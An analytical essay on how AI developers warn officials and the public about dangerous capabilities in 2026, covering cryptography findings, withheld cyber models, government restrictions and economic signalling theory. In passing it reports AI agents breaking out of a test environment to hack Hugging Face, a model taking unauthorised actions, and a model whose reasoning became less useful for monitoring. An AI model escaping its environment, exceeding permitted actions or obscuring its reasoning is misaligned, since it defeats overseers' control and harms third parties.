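Cryptography is the mathematics that protects bank logins, private messages and most other traffic on the internet. Maintainers can often fix an ordinary bug by changing a few lines of code, but when an encryption algorithm turns out to be weak, everyone who uses it has to switch to another. The US government already wanted a switch of this kind, to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to resist future quantum computers.

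In July Anthropic had openly published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview and names the targets. One attack significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum scheme for digital signatures. The other works against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave criminals nothing to exploit straight away.

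Later findings did affect systems in use, and the companies handled them differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official US post-quantum standards. Both companies brought forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

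By then the public had heard pieces of the story in a confusing order. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reconstructed the week:

- On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers thought the attack impractical.
- On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and eavesdrops for the US government, called for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies. Eight large technology companies backed the call.
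- The same day, the NSA and two other government offices declared that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
- Over the following days Bitcoin fell sharply and the shares of cybersecurity companies rose.

On Saturday a US official told reporters that people didn't need to hoard food. The joint statement clarified that the secret weaknesses were unrelated to the attack Anthropic had published on Monday.

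The argument for a vague warning is that the main advice is the same whichever algorithm is weak. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks in published guidance to remove several unapproved encryption methods and move faster to quantum-resistant ones. Operators could start without knowing how the attack works, and an attacker would learn little from the guidance. But most organisations can't replace everything at once, and they can't tell what to replace first without knowing what is broken. Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert, objected in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government would not identify the weak encryption and that the experts who could explain the danger were staying quiet. Soghoian called panic an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade and wanted the government to brief cryptographers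 and let them speak.

Outsiders also had very little to check. Anthropic had at least published fingerprints of its hidden reports in April, but in December the companies asked the public to rely on their word and the government's. According to The Record, though, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

### How private notice led to a request for a pause

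The cryptography case suggests that telling officials quietly does not spare a developer the restrictions that a public warning can bring. The New York Times reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request. A Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added Google to the list. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google's work had stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic had paused in October.

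*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traced the request to private conversations that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI standards centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. This alarmed the NSA. Some intelligence officials also feared that China would steal the work, since the labs are responsible for their own security. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

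On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed the reports of a requested pause. But an agency could truthfully deny that it is slowing AI and still have asked for a halt in one narrow field. The reports of a request come mostly from unnamed people, but some of the evidence is on the record. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that the government "correctly has decided they get to make" the decision about who gets to see such work and when. The joint statement announces no pause, but in it the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They would have had little reason to cite it if nobody had suggested slowing down. Some kind of request looks likely, but outsiders don't know its terms or whether a company could have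 refused.

According to Reuters, the NSA has shown the companies proposed rules under which people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any significant code-breaking result first. The companies had given private notice voluntarily, and the rules would make it mandatory. Reuters could not determine whether the government meant these as formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the most stringent US restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

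Altman defended the government's role, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". Soghoian told Reuters that the effort was doomed because foreign companies would do the research themselves, and that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". Even if the pause works, it delays the developer. One of the Reuters sources estimated that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, at a time when some people thought Chinese models were only 90 days behind. Clearances would also shut out many foreign researchers at American companies, and some could lose access to their own results.

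The government has serious reasons for caution, since a stolen method for breaking encryption would be extremely damaging. But a restriction that follows a private warning is harder for outsiders to judge or challenge than one that follows a public one. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime". Outsiders cannot tell whether those decisions were sensible, and VandeHei says the administration's reasons for keeping them quiet are unclear.

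### Announcing the danger and holding the model back

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google both went public about models that they were holding back because of hacking skill.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety rules. On 8 August, iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra because the company's tests could not rule out that the model had reached that level. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws and turn them into working attacks on "many well-protected systems" without human direction.

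This is a stronger claim than independent testers could confirm for Mythos Preview in April, when the British government's simulated networks had no active defenders. Anthropic had also chosen to hold Mythos Preview back, outside its formal policy, whereas OpenAI's rules required extra safeguards once a model reached the threshold. A rule written in advance makes it harder to improvise a dramatic announcement, though OpenAI both wrote the rule and judged whether Astra had reached the threshold.

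OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and planned to monitor its activity for signs that someone had got past the safeguards. *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, quotes the company's admission that these measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the general public would get the model soon, but only a limited group of testers would get its full hacking ability. Anthropic had separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5 in much the same way in June.

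Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI had released the model to the public by 4 September. The delay of about a month after the August pause gave OpenAI time to work on safeguards, but the few days between the confirmed warning and the release were nearly useless as notice to defenders. IAPS cites a survey of organisations that run industrial equipment, such as power grids and water plants, in which only 15% installed security patches monthly or more often, so most of them could not have changed anything in those few days.

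InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) summarises the evidence in the system card. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning had become substantially less useful for spotting misbehaviour. This is a problem for OpenAI because its case for release rests partly on monitoring what the model does. It can still monitor Astra's actions, but it is less able to detect an attack before it happens.

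OpenAI had other reasons to look careful that month. Some of its AI agents had recently broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In response, the company had paused much of its model development for two weeks, although Astra was not involved. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had to impress investors and reassure governments at the same time.

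On 28 September CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI gave up sales of a finished model, which it had not done with GPT-6 Astra. But it kept selling new models. It had released GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same generation, days before, and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available by November.

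Google announced its own restricted release on 30 September, giving Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts so that hackers could not misuse it. Koray Kavukçuoğlu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google also promised the US government early access, which it described as voluntary. From the start it planned to widen access to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan once it was satisfied that the model was robust, according to Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*. In October it published the long *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers outside testing, monitoring after launch and a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program. By December,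 Gemini 4 was among the strongest models the public could use.

In practice, "withholding" a model has usually meant delaying public access to it or a successor. The public got GPT-6 Astra about a month after OpenAI's pause, and a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra within about two months. Even Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said it did not plan to release generally, had a public successor nine weeks later. Such a delay can help a lot when a company is building filters or a browser maker is fixing bugs, but it is very short for a hospital with equipment it can't easily take offline.

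### What the Mythos warning set in motion

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon met with banks about the danger, and other central banks took it up too. Banks were an obvious early concern because they depend on old, complicated software and a successful attack on one can disrupt others.

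The largest change came in US policy. Until then, President Trump's administration had opposed most regulation of AI, citing the need to keep America's lead. On 2 June it published an executive order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the order created an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" that lets federal agencies examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before their developers release them. A developer whose model the government selects would have to share it before launch and might lose a month of sales. The order also told agencies to prioritise cybersecurity and expand access to AI tools for defence, but the Stimson Center found these parts vague.

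The Stimson Center credits Mythos with the change of course. The evidence for this is circumstantial: the order came eight weeks after the announcement, and the new body deals with cybersecurity rather than AI risk in general. Other developers' models were improving quickly at the same tasks, and by May OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 had matched one of Mythos Preview's best-known results. The Stimson Center also points out that the order followed a public clash over the military's use of Claude, so officials already angry with Anthropic may have had another reason to want a say over its releases. The warning probably made the order easier to justify and brought it forward, but the government might have adopted something similar anyway.

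It is also unclear how much the order requires of developers. In late September, nearly four months after the order, Google was still calling its early access voluntary. VandeHei's account of rejected models suggests that companies may find it hard to decline. The order could be stricter in practice than on paper, particularly for companies that want government contracts or need the government's goodwill.

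Other governments were speaking in similar terms by June. Intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned of AI-powered attacks. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes them as saying "the timeline is not years, it is months". The agencies named no company, although public discussion at the time centred on Anthropic's models.

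On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies made much the same point without tying it to a particular product, in an open letter about the "limited window" for strengthening defences. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that the companies expected hospitals, water plants and other critical services to face large numbers of attacks as hacking skill became cheaper. A shared warning like this gives officials less to use against any one company and does less to advertise any one model, but it also gives defenders less information about what to fix.

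### Who is left out when only partners get the model

The Stimson Center's main objection to restricted release is that it gives too much power to Anthropic and a few other companies, which decide with US agencies who can use the best models and benefit from AI. Foreign countries learn that Washington can cut off their access at will, and may turn to Chinese systems instead. Less friendly companies could later cite safety to shut out users they dislike. The think tank also fears that officials will spend their attention and money on keeping models away from attackers and neglect the patching and upgrades that would protect people whichever model an attacker has.

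IAPS, which is more sympathetic to restrictions, found large gaps in who received help. The known members of Project Glasswing were mostly big technology companies. They did not appear to include major makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, whose products run power grids and factories. Volunteers who maintain open-source software were also at a disadvantage. Anthropic did not publish a full list of Glasswing's participants, so outsiders can't tell how much of its free credit reached volunteers. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, and few independent researchers would spend thousands of dollars to report bugs to projects that pay little or nothing for them.

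One argument against a general release is that it would help attackers sooner than it would help most defenders. An attacker can use a new tool the same day, but a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch and install it on every affected machine. A public patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. IAPS reports that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026. These figures probably exaggerate the fall, because the average can't yet include slower attacks on recently disclosed flaws. But even a much smaller drop would leave little time for an organisation that installs patches once a quarter.

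The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been the right choice for Mythos, but objects to restriction as a long-term policy. It cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones, and it expects an open model with Mythos's abilities within a year. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to use the time before then. IAPS wants to keep differential access but widen it, with a version of Project Glasswing for industrial equipment and public money for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software. Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June.

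Wider access would not solve the problem by itself. Maintainers were already far behind in patching the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and a better tool for finding flaws would have added to their backlog. This weakens the argument for releasing the model to everyone and strengthens the Stimson Center's argument for spending on repairs. Yet while the administration was setting up its screening of new models, it proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps hospitals and utilities defend themselves.

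## When a warning carries information: the theory of signals

A developer that warns about its model has to convince listeners who mostly can't run the tests themselves and who know that it gains from looking powerful. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1970s in job applicants, sellers and lobbyists, who also know more than the people they are trying to persuade. Their work suggests that a warning carries more information when the developer would have been less likely to give it about an ordinary model.

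### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

In an invented example, an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous. Labs issue a warning 80% of the time when a model is dangerous and 50% of the time when it isn't, since a warning brings attention either way. Out of 100 such models, 30 are dangerous, and 24 of those come with a warning. Of the 70 that aren't dangerous, 35 also come with a warning. So 24 of the 59 warnings are true, and a warning should raise the official's estimate from 30% to about 41%.

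Now suppose that warnings become damaging to the labs that issue them, which deters bluffers more than honest labs. Labs then warn 60% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. That produces 18 true warnings and 7 false ones, so a warning raises the official's belief that the danger is real to 18/25, or 0.72.

| | Warning rate if the danger is real | Warning rate if it isn't | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence | Dangerous models per 100 with no warning |
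|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap warnings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 6 |
| Costly warnings | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 12 |

A warning's credibility depends on the ratio between the two warning rates, which is 1.6 when developers face a small penalty for warning and 6 when they face a large one. The larger penalty makes warnings more credible, but it also doubles the number of dangerous models released without one.

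The listener's prior belief also matters. Someone who gave the danger only a 5% chance would put it at 24% after the same costly warning. Two careful listeners can therefore agree on how costly Anthropic's Mythos warning was and still disagree about whether to believe it.

### Why the cost has to fall more heavily on the bluffer

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when a demanding act can distinguish two kinds of sender. In his example, an employer can't tell which applicants are productive. One group does work worth 1 and the other work worth 2. Education doesn't change anyone's output in the example, but y units of it require y in money, time and effort from the less productive group and only y/2 from the more productive group.

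Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than taking the wage of 1. A more productive applicant who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better. Only the productive applicants study, so the employer's belief about educated people is correct. Spence calls such a belief self-confirming. The same holds for any requirement between 1 and 2.

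Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for people who have the quality in question. If education cost everyone the same, productive and less productive applicants would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing. His example also shows that signals can be wasteful. The employer learns no more from an education requirement of 1.9 than from one of 1.1, but meeting the higher requirement costs productive applicants more. Similarly, a lab that withholds a model for a year may convince no more people than it would have with a shorter delay.

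By Spence's condition, reporting a real flaw in FreeBSD is a good signal of a model's skill, because it is easy for a lab whose model can find one and very hard for a lab whose model can't. Free usage credits are weak evidence of danger, since they cost a lab much the same whether or not its model is dangerous. Withholding a model is a poor signal of its power, because labs with weak models lose few sales by doing so. It becomes better evidence of concern once outsiders know from other sources that customers would have paid for the model.

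### What free and uncheckable words can convey

A signal is cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that cheap talk can still carry some information. In their model, a sender who knows the facts gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender can't credibly report the exact truth, and in equilibrium reports only which of several ranges it falls in.

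Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the public wants to take precautions that match it. The lab likes attention, so it wants precautions 0.1 higher than the danger warrants. If the public took exact figures at face value, a lab whose model had a danger level of 0.5 would report 0.6, and the public would soon learn to discount the lab's reports.

A lab can still inform the public by using vaguer language. Suppose the lab says only "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above 0.3. The public's best guess is 0.15 when it hears "low" and 0.65 when it hears "high". A lab at exactly 0.3 wants precautions of 0.4, halfway between the two guesses, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. Every lab below 0.3 prefers "low" and every lab above it prefers "high", so no lab has a reason to lie. If the lab wanted precautions that were too high by 0.25 or more,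 the public would learn nothing even from these two words.

Crawford and Sobel found that talk can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in one of the proofs, and the theorem stands. A lab and the public both want to avoid a disaster, so the public shouldn't ignore a lab's unsupported claims altogether. But it should expect them to support only rough distinctions, such as "worse than last year's models", and be wary of anything more precise.

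### Evidence that a company can show or hide

Some of a lab's claims can be checked, which changes the problem. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into a tradition that follows Crawford and Sobel and one that began with Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), who assumed a speaker can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. A software flaw that the maintainer has confirmed and fixed is evidence of this kind.

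Grossman and Milgrom found that companies that can prove their quality have a strong reason to do so. If sellers' goods range evenly in quality from 0 to 100 and every seller keeps quiet, buyers will pay for the average quality, which is 50. Every seller above 50 then gains by showing its proof. The remaining sellers average 25, so those above 25 come forward too. This continues until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain, and buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent.

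Real companies often stay silent without anyone assuming the worst. One explanation, from Dye (1985), is that outsiders may not know whether the company has any evidence to show. If only half of the sellers have proof of their quality, a seller with proof of poor quality can hide among those with no proof. With the same even spread of quality, every seller below about 41 keeps quiet, and buyers can't fairly treat silence as an admission.

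AI labs are often in Dye's situation. Outsiders can't tell a lab that never tested its model for hacking skill from one that tested it and disliked the result, which gives labs some reason not to test. A rule that every lab must run certain tests would remove the excuse of not having tested, because everyone would know that the results exist.

Security is another reason for labs to stay silent, and sometimes a good one. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it couldn't safely publish most of the flaws the model had found, so its claim of "thousands" was fairly close to cheap talk.

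The theory also assumes that everyone agrees whether more of a quality is better. Buyers want a reliable product, and a seller is glad to prove that it has one. People don't agree in this way about an AI model's hacking skill. The digital rights group CDT (2025), commenting on a draft report on AI policy in California, pointed out that companies may see disclosing hazardous capabilities as a risk to their reputation. If a lab says nothing, a buyer may conclude that its model is weak, while an official may conclude that the lab is hiding something.

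### When buyers and officials hear the same warning

Announcing faulty brakes doesn't help a carmaker sell cars, but warning about a model's hacking skill can help an AI lab sell the model, because security companies want to buy the same skill that alarms officials. The lab would therefore like buyers to think its model is very strong and officials to think it is harmless. If it could speak to each group separately, neither would have much reason to believe it.

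Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied how a speaker's honesty can change when two listeners hear the same message. They use the term mutual discipline for cases where the speaker would mislead each listener in private but tells the truth in public, because a lie that pleases one listener would hurt the speaker too much with the other. They call it subversion when the speaker would have been honest with one listener in private, but the other's presence prevents it.

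An example with made-up payoffs shows how both can arise with AI warnings. Suppose an "honest lab" has a dangerous model and a "bluffing lab" has an ordinary one. Publicity from a warning is worth 4 to either lab. The honest lab's warning also reduces the danger, which is worth another 5 to that lab. If the government responds to a warning by restricting the model, the lab loses 20. Staying silent is worth 0.

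| Chance that a public warning leads to restriction | Honest lab gains (9 − 20 × chance) | Bluffing lab gains (4 − 20 × chance) | Who warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 2 | Both |
| 0.3 | 3 | −2 | Only the honest lab |
| 0.6 | −3 | −8 | Neither |

A bluffing lab stops issuing warnings once the risk of restriction passes 0.2, and an honest lab stops once it passes 0.45. At a risk of 0.1, every lab warns, so a warning is worthless as evidence. At 0.3, only honest labs warn, so a warning proves that the danger is real. At 0.6, no lab warns, even when the danger is serious. Warnings are therefore most informative when restriction is a real possibility but fairly unlikely.

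Suppose instead that the lab warns officials privately. It gets no publicity, so an honest lab gains 5 − 20 × risk and a bluffer can only lose. At a risk of 0.1, the honest lab gains 3 and gives the warning, while the bluffer stays silent. Officials can therefore believe a private warning, although publicity would make a warning at the same risk uninformative, as in Farrell and Gibbons's subversion.

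At 0.3 it is the other way round. The honest lab would keep quiet rather than lose 1 by telling officials privately, but it gains 3 by warning in public. The publicity that makes people suspect the warning also makes an honest warning worth the risk in this case.

Anthropic and OpenAI's private notice about cryptography fits this example if they thought restriction was unlikely or cared a great deal about the harm. By the autumn, they had reportedly been asked to pause that research. A lab that uses this case to judge the risk of giving private notice will assume a higher risk next time.

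### When officials test before they restrict

Officials could try to be fairer by testing a model before they restrict it. Suppose, in the example, that the tests are good but imperfect, so a warning leads to restriction with probability 0.6 for the honest lab and 0.1 for the bluffer. The honest lab now expects 9 − 12 = −3 and stays silent. The bluffer expects 4 − 2 = 2 and issues its warning, so the only warnings officials receive are false.

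The policy has this perverse effect because it reverses Spence's condition, so a lab now loses more by issuing a true warning than a false one. Officials aren't fooled, since they run the tests, but the public hears warnings only from labs with nothing to warn about. Officials who rely on warnings to choose which models to test would also choose the wrong ones.

One remedy is to make bluffers lose more when they are exposed. If they lose more than 2 on average, in customers or trust, they stop warning. This removes the false alarms but doesn't bring back the true ones, because the honest lab still expects to lose 3 by warning. For the honest lab to gain by warning, the government would have to respond more mildly to warnings that turn out to be true. A shorter restriction, or one that covered fewer customers, might reduce the lab's loss from 20 to less than 15, which would be enough.

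How informative a warning is depends largely on whether it triggers an official test. If officials test every important model anyway, a lab runs the same risk of restriction whether it warns or not. Labs with dangerous models and labs that are bluffing will then both warn, and the public will have to learn about the danger from the test results. But the public may never see those results, in which case a bluffing lab has little to fear from the test. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) cites a TechCrunch article from July about how little the US government reveals of its evaluations, including those of OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable.

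The example also keeps the value of publicity fixed at 4, but if only bluffers warned, buyers would eventually notice and warnings would stop attracting them. In Spence's model, the employer hires repeatedly and corrects mistaken beliefs. Major AI warnings have been much rarer than hires, so buyers and officials may hold mistaken beliefs about them for years.

### Four ways to pay for credibility

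Theories of signalling reached AI policy mainly through international relations, where governments try to convince rivals that a threat or promise is serious. In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied them to governments and AI companies in CSET's *Decoding Intentions*. They define a costly signal as a statement or action that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. In Spence's theory, by contrast, sending the signal is itself costly. The CSET definition suits promises better than factual claims, because a lab can break a vow to hold back a model, whereas its claim that the model can attack a browser is simply right or wrong.

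CSET distinguishes four kinds of costly signal, using a scheme from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). They differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour changes that cost. The last column applies the scheme to cases from 2026.

| Kind | When the sender pays | Whether later behaviour changes the cost | CSET's example | A recent case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
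| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models | Anthropic's promise to report on Project Glasswing within 90 days |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Large investments in testing facilities | Anthropic's $4 million for open-source security groups |
| Instalment costs | Over time | No | Continuing verification of AI systems | Sales that Anthropic gave up while it restricted Mythos Preview |
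| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes: the sender can earn the money back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | Work on the safeguards that let Anthropic sell Fable 5 |

These cost categories don't always fit exactly. Project Glasswing's free credits look like a sunk cost, but they become a reducible cost if the participants turn into paying customers.

### The comparison that angered Sam Altman

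*Decoding Intentions* compared two companies' attempts to show that they were developing AI responsibly. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks thought well of it, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judged it less successful as a signal of the company's commitment to safety, because ChatGPT, released four months earlier, had overshadowed it. OpenAI meant ChatGPT to be a low-key "research preview", but its success frightened competitors into hurrying. Google, for example, created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster.

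Anthropic kept its chatbot, Claude, off the market until another company had a similarly capable product. The three researchers counted the lost revenue as an instalment cost and thought that accepting it made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible. They wrote that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since given a similar account. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the decision to delay Claude's release "very commercially expensive". NDTV reports that he said the company had worried about starting an arms race, and that it launched Claude 1 in March 2023. The delay is documented, but the evidence for how much revenue Anthropic lost, and why it accepted the loss, comes largely from Anthropic itself. A reputation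 for caution may also have won back some of the money, which would make the cost partly reducible.

Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out. The New York Times reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her that the paper seemed to criticise his company's safety work while praising Anthropic's. In an email to colleagues that the newspaper saw, he wrote that he had reprimanded her, and that the paper was dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating its use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he added. Toner defended the paper as academic work about how hard it is for the public to judge the intentions of countries and companies.

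Altman had a point about how outsiders might treat a board member's criticism. A board member who criticises her own company strains her relations with it and may lose her seat, so outsiders have good reason to take her seriously. An investigator could quote her as an insider, whatever audience she was writing for. But the reported parts of the email concern the damage the paper might do and don't show that its comparison was wrong.

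The disagreement soon became part of a larger conflict. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a New Yorker report, based on one source, that Altman played board members against each other to force Toner out. The board dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned within five days. Toner later said that matters had come to a head after the paper (Fortune, 2024), but she traced the dismissal to years in which the board "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". The paper looks more like a trigger than the underlying cause.

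By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic no longer fitted the roles they had in the paper. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Toner called OpenAI's pause in August a positive sign and said that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic then revealed it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. At least in April, Anthropic had also avoided the mismatch that weakened GPT-4's system card, by publishing a system card for a model it was keeping from the public. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* calls this an unusual step.

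### Why promises lose their force

A tying-hands signal works only if somebody punishes the sender for breaking its word. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified dangers. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. The institute campaigns on the risks of AI and grades companies harshly, but its panel still ranked Anthropic first. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic received a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. If the penalty for dropping a pledge is a mediocre grade that rivals share, a company risked little by making it.

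*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons why promises about powerful AI are especially hard to believe. The paper is about whether the United States could reassure other countries, but both reasons also apply to companies. The first is that power may shift. Once the sender has a far stronger system, it could gain so much by breaking its promise that a penalty that looks large today may seem trivial. For example, a lab can more easily keep a promise to withhold a model that would bring in millions than one that would bring in billions.

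The sender itself may also change. Most signalling models assume that an honest sender stays honest, but the people in charge can leave or come to want different things. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other people who had led safety or alignment work. Their successors may be just as careful, but anyone who trusted a promise because of the people who made it has to judge the company again.

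### Honest mistakes, reputations and other listeners

In signalling models, the sender usually knows the truth, but labs often don't. A lab that sincerely overestimates the danger of its model expects a warning to reduce that danger, so in the payoff example it warns at a risk of 0.3, just as the honest lab does. Raising the cost of warnings enough to deter this lab would also deter the labs that are right. If all the false warnings in the costly case above are sincere mistakes, only better measurement can raise the listener's belief much above 0.72.

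Spence also deliberately left out senders who return to the market often enough to build a reputation. The leading labs announce new models every few months, and a lab that expects to warn again has a reason to be accurate now. But that reason is weak unless people can find out afterwards whether the lab was right. Seven years after GPT-2, people still disagree about whether OpenAI's caution prevented any harm. The public may also blame the whole industry for one company's false alarm, so that the company that raised it bears only part of the blame.

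Warnings reach employees and rivals as well as buyers and officials. A warning may reassure employees who would leave a company they thought was reckless. Some of them have also seen the test results and could contradict an exaggeration. Rivals learn what is possible and may speed up their own work. *Decoding Intentions* found that the launch of ChatGPT had this effect on rivals, even though OpenAI had not intended it as a message to anyone. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes an open problem for companies that want to show good intentions: one signal can mean different things to different people, and its meaning can shift as companies learn to exploit it.

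Listeners also don't weigh evidence the way signaling models assume. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo's study of how governments judge their adversaries, finds that political leaders sometimes ignore costly signals and pay more attention to vivid, personal information. A 27-year-old flaw in a famously secure operating system is more vivid than a success rate on known browser bugs, which may help explain why the headlines in April were about bug-finding.

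## Telling a safety warning from an advertisement

Vivid details also make good advertising. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, many commentators concluded that the purpose of its warning was to advertise. Some of them treated the company's gain from the warning as a reason to disbelieve it, but a company can profit from saying something true.

### The argument that fear sells

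Two days after the Mythos announcement, Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Olson noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke in 2023 of a risk to humanity's existence, and that he and his peers had since moved on to warning about lost jobs. The change looked to Olson like a new sales pitch replacing one that had grown stale. It may also reflect better technology, since the chatbots of 2023 could do far less office work on their own.

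The technology writer Brian Merchant had made the same complaint in the Los Angeles Times in 2023, arguing that the start-ups selling AI wanted people to be afraid of it. Naureckas (2026), writing for the media watchdog FAIR, quotes Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who thinks the AI industry has relied on overwrought claims from the beginning and had called earlier products too dangerous to release. In April, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that Anthropic tends to release an alarming study alongside each new model.

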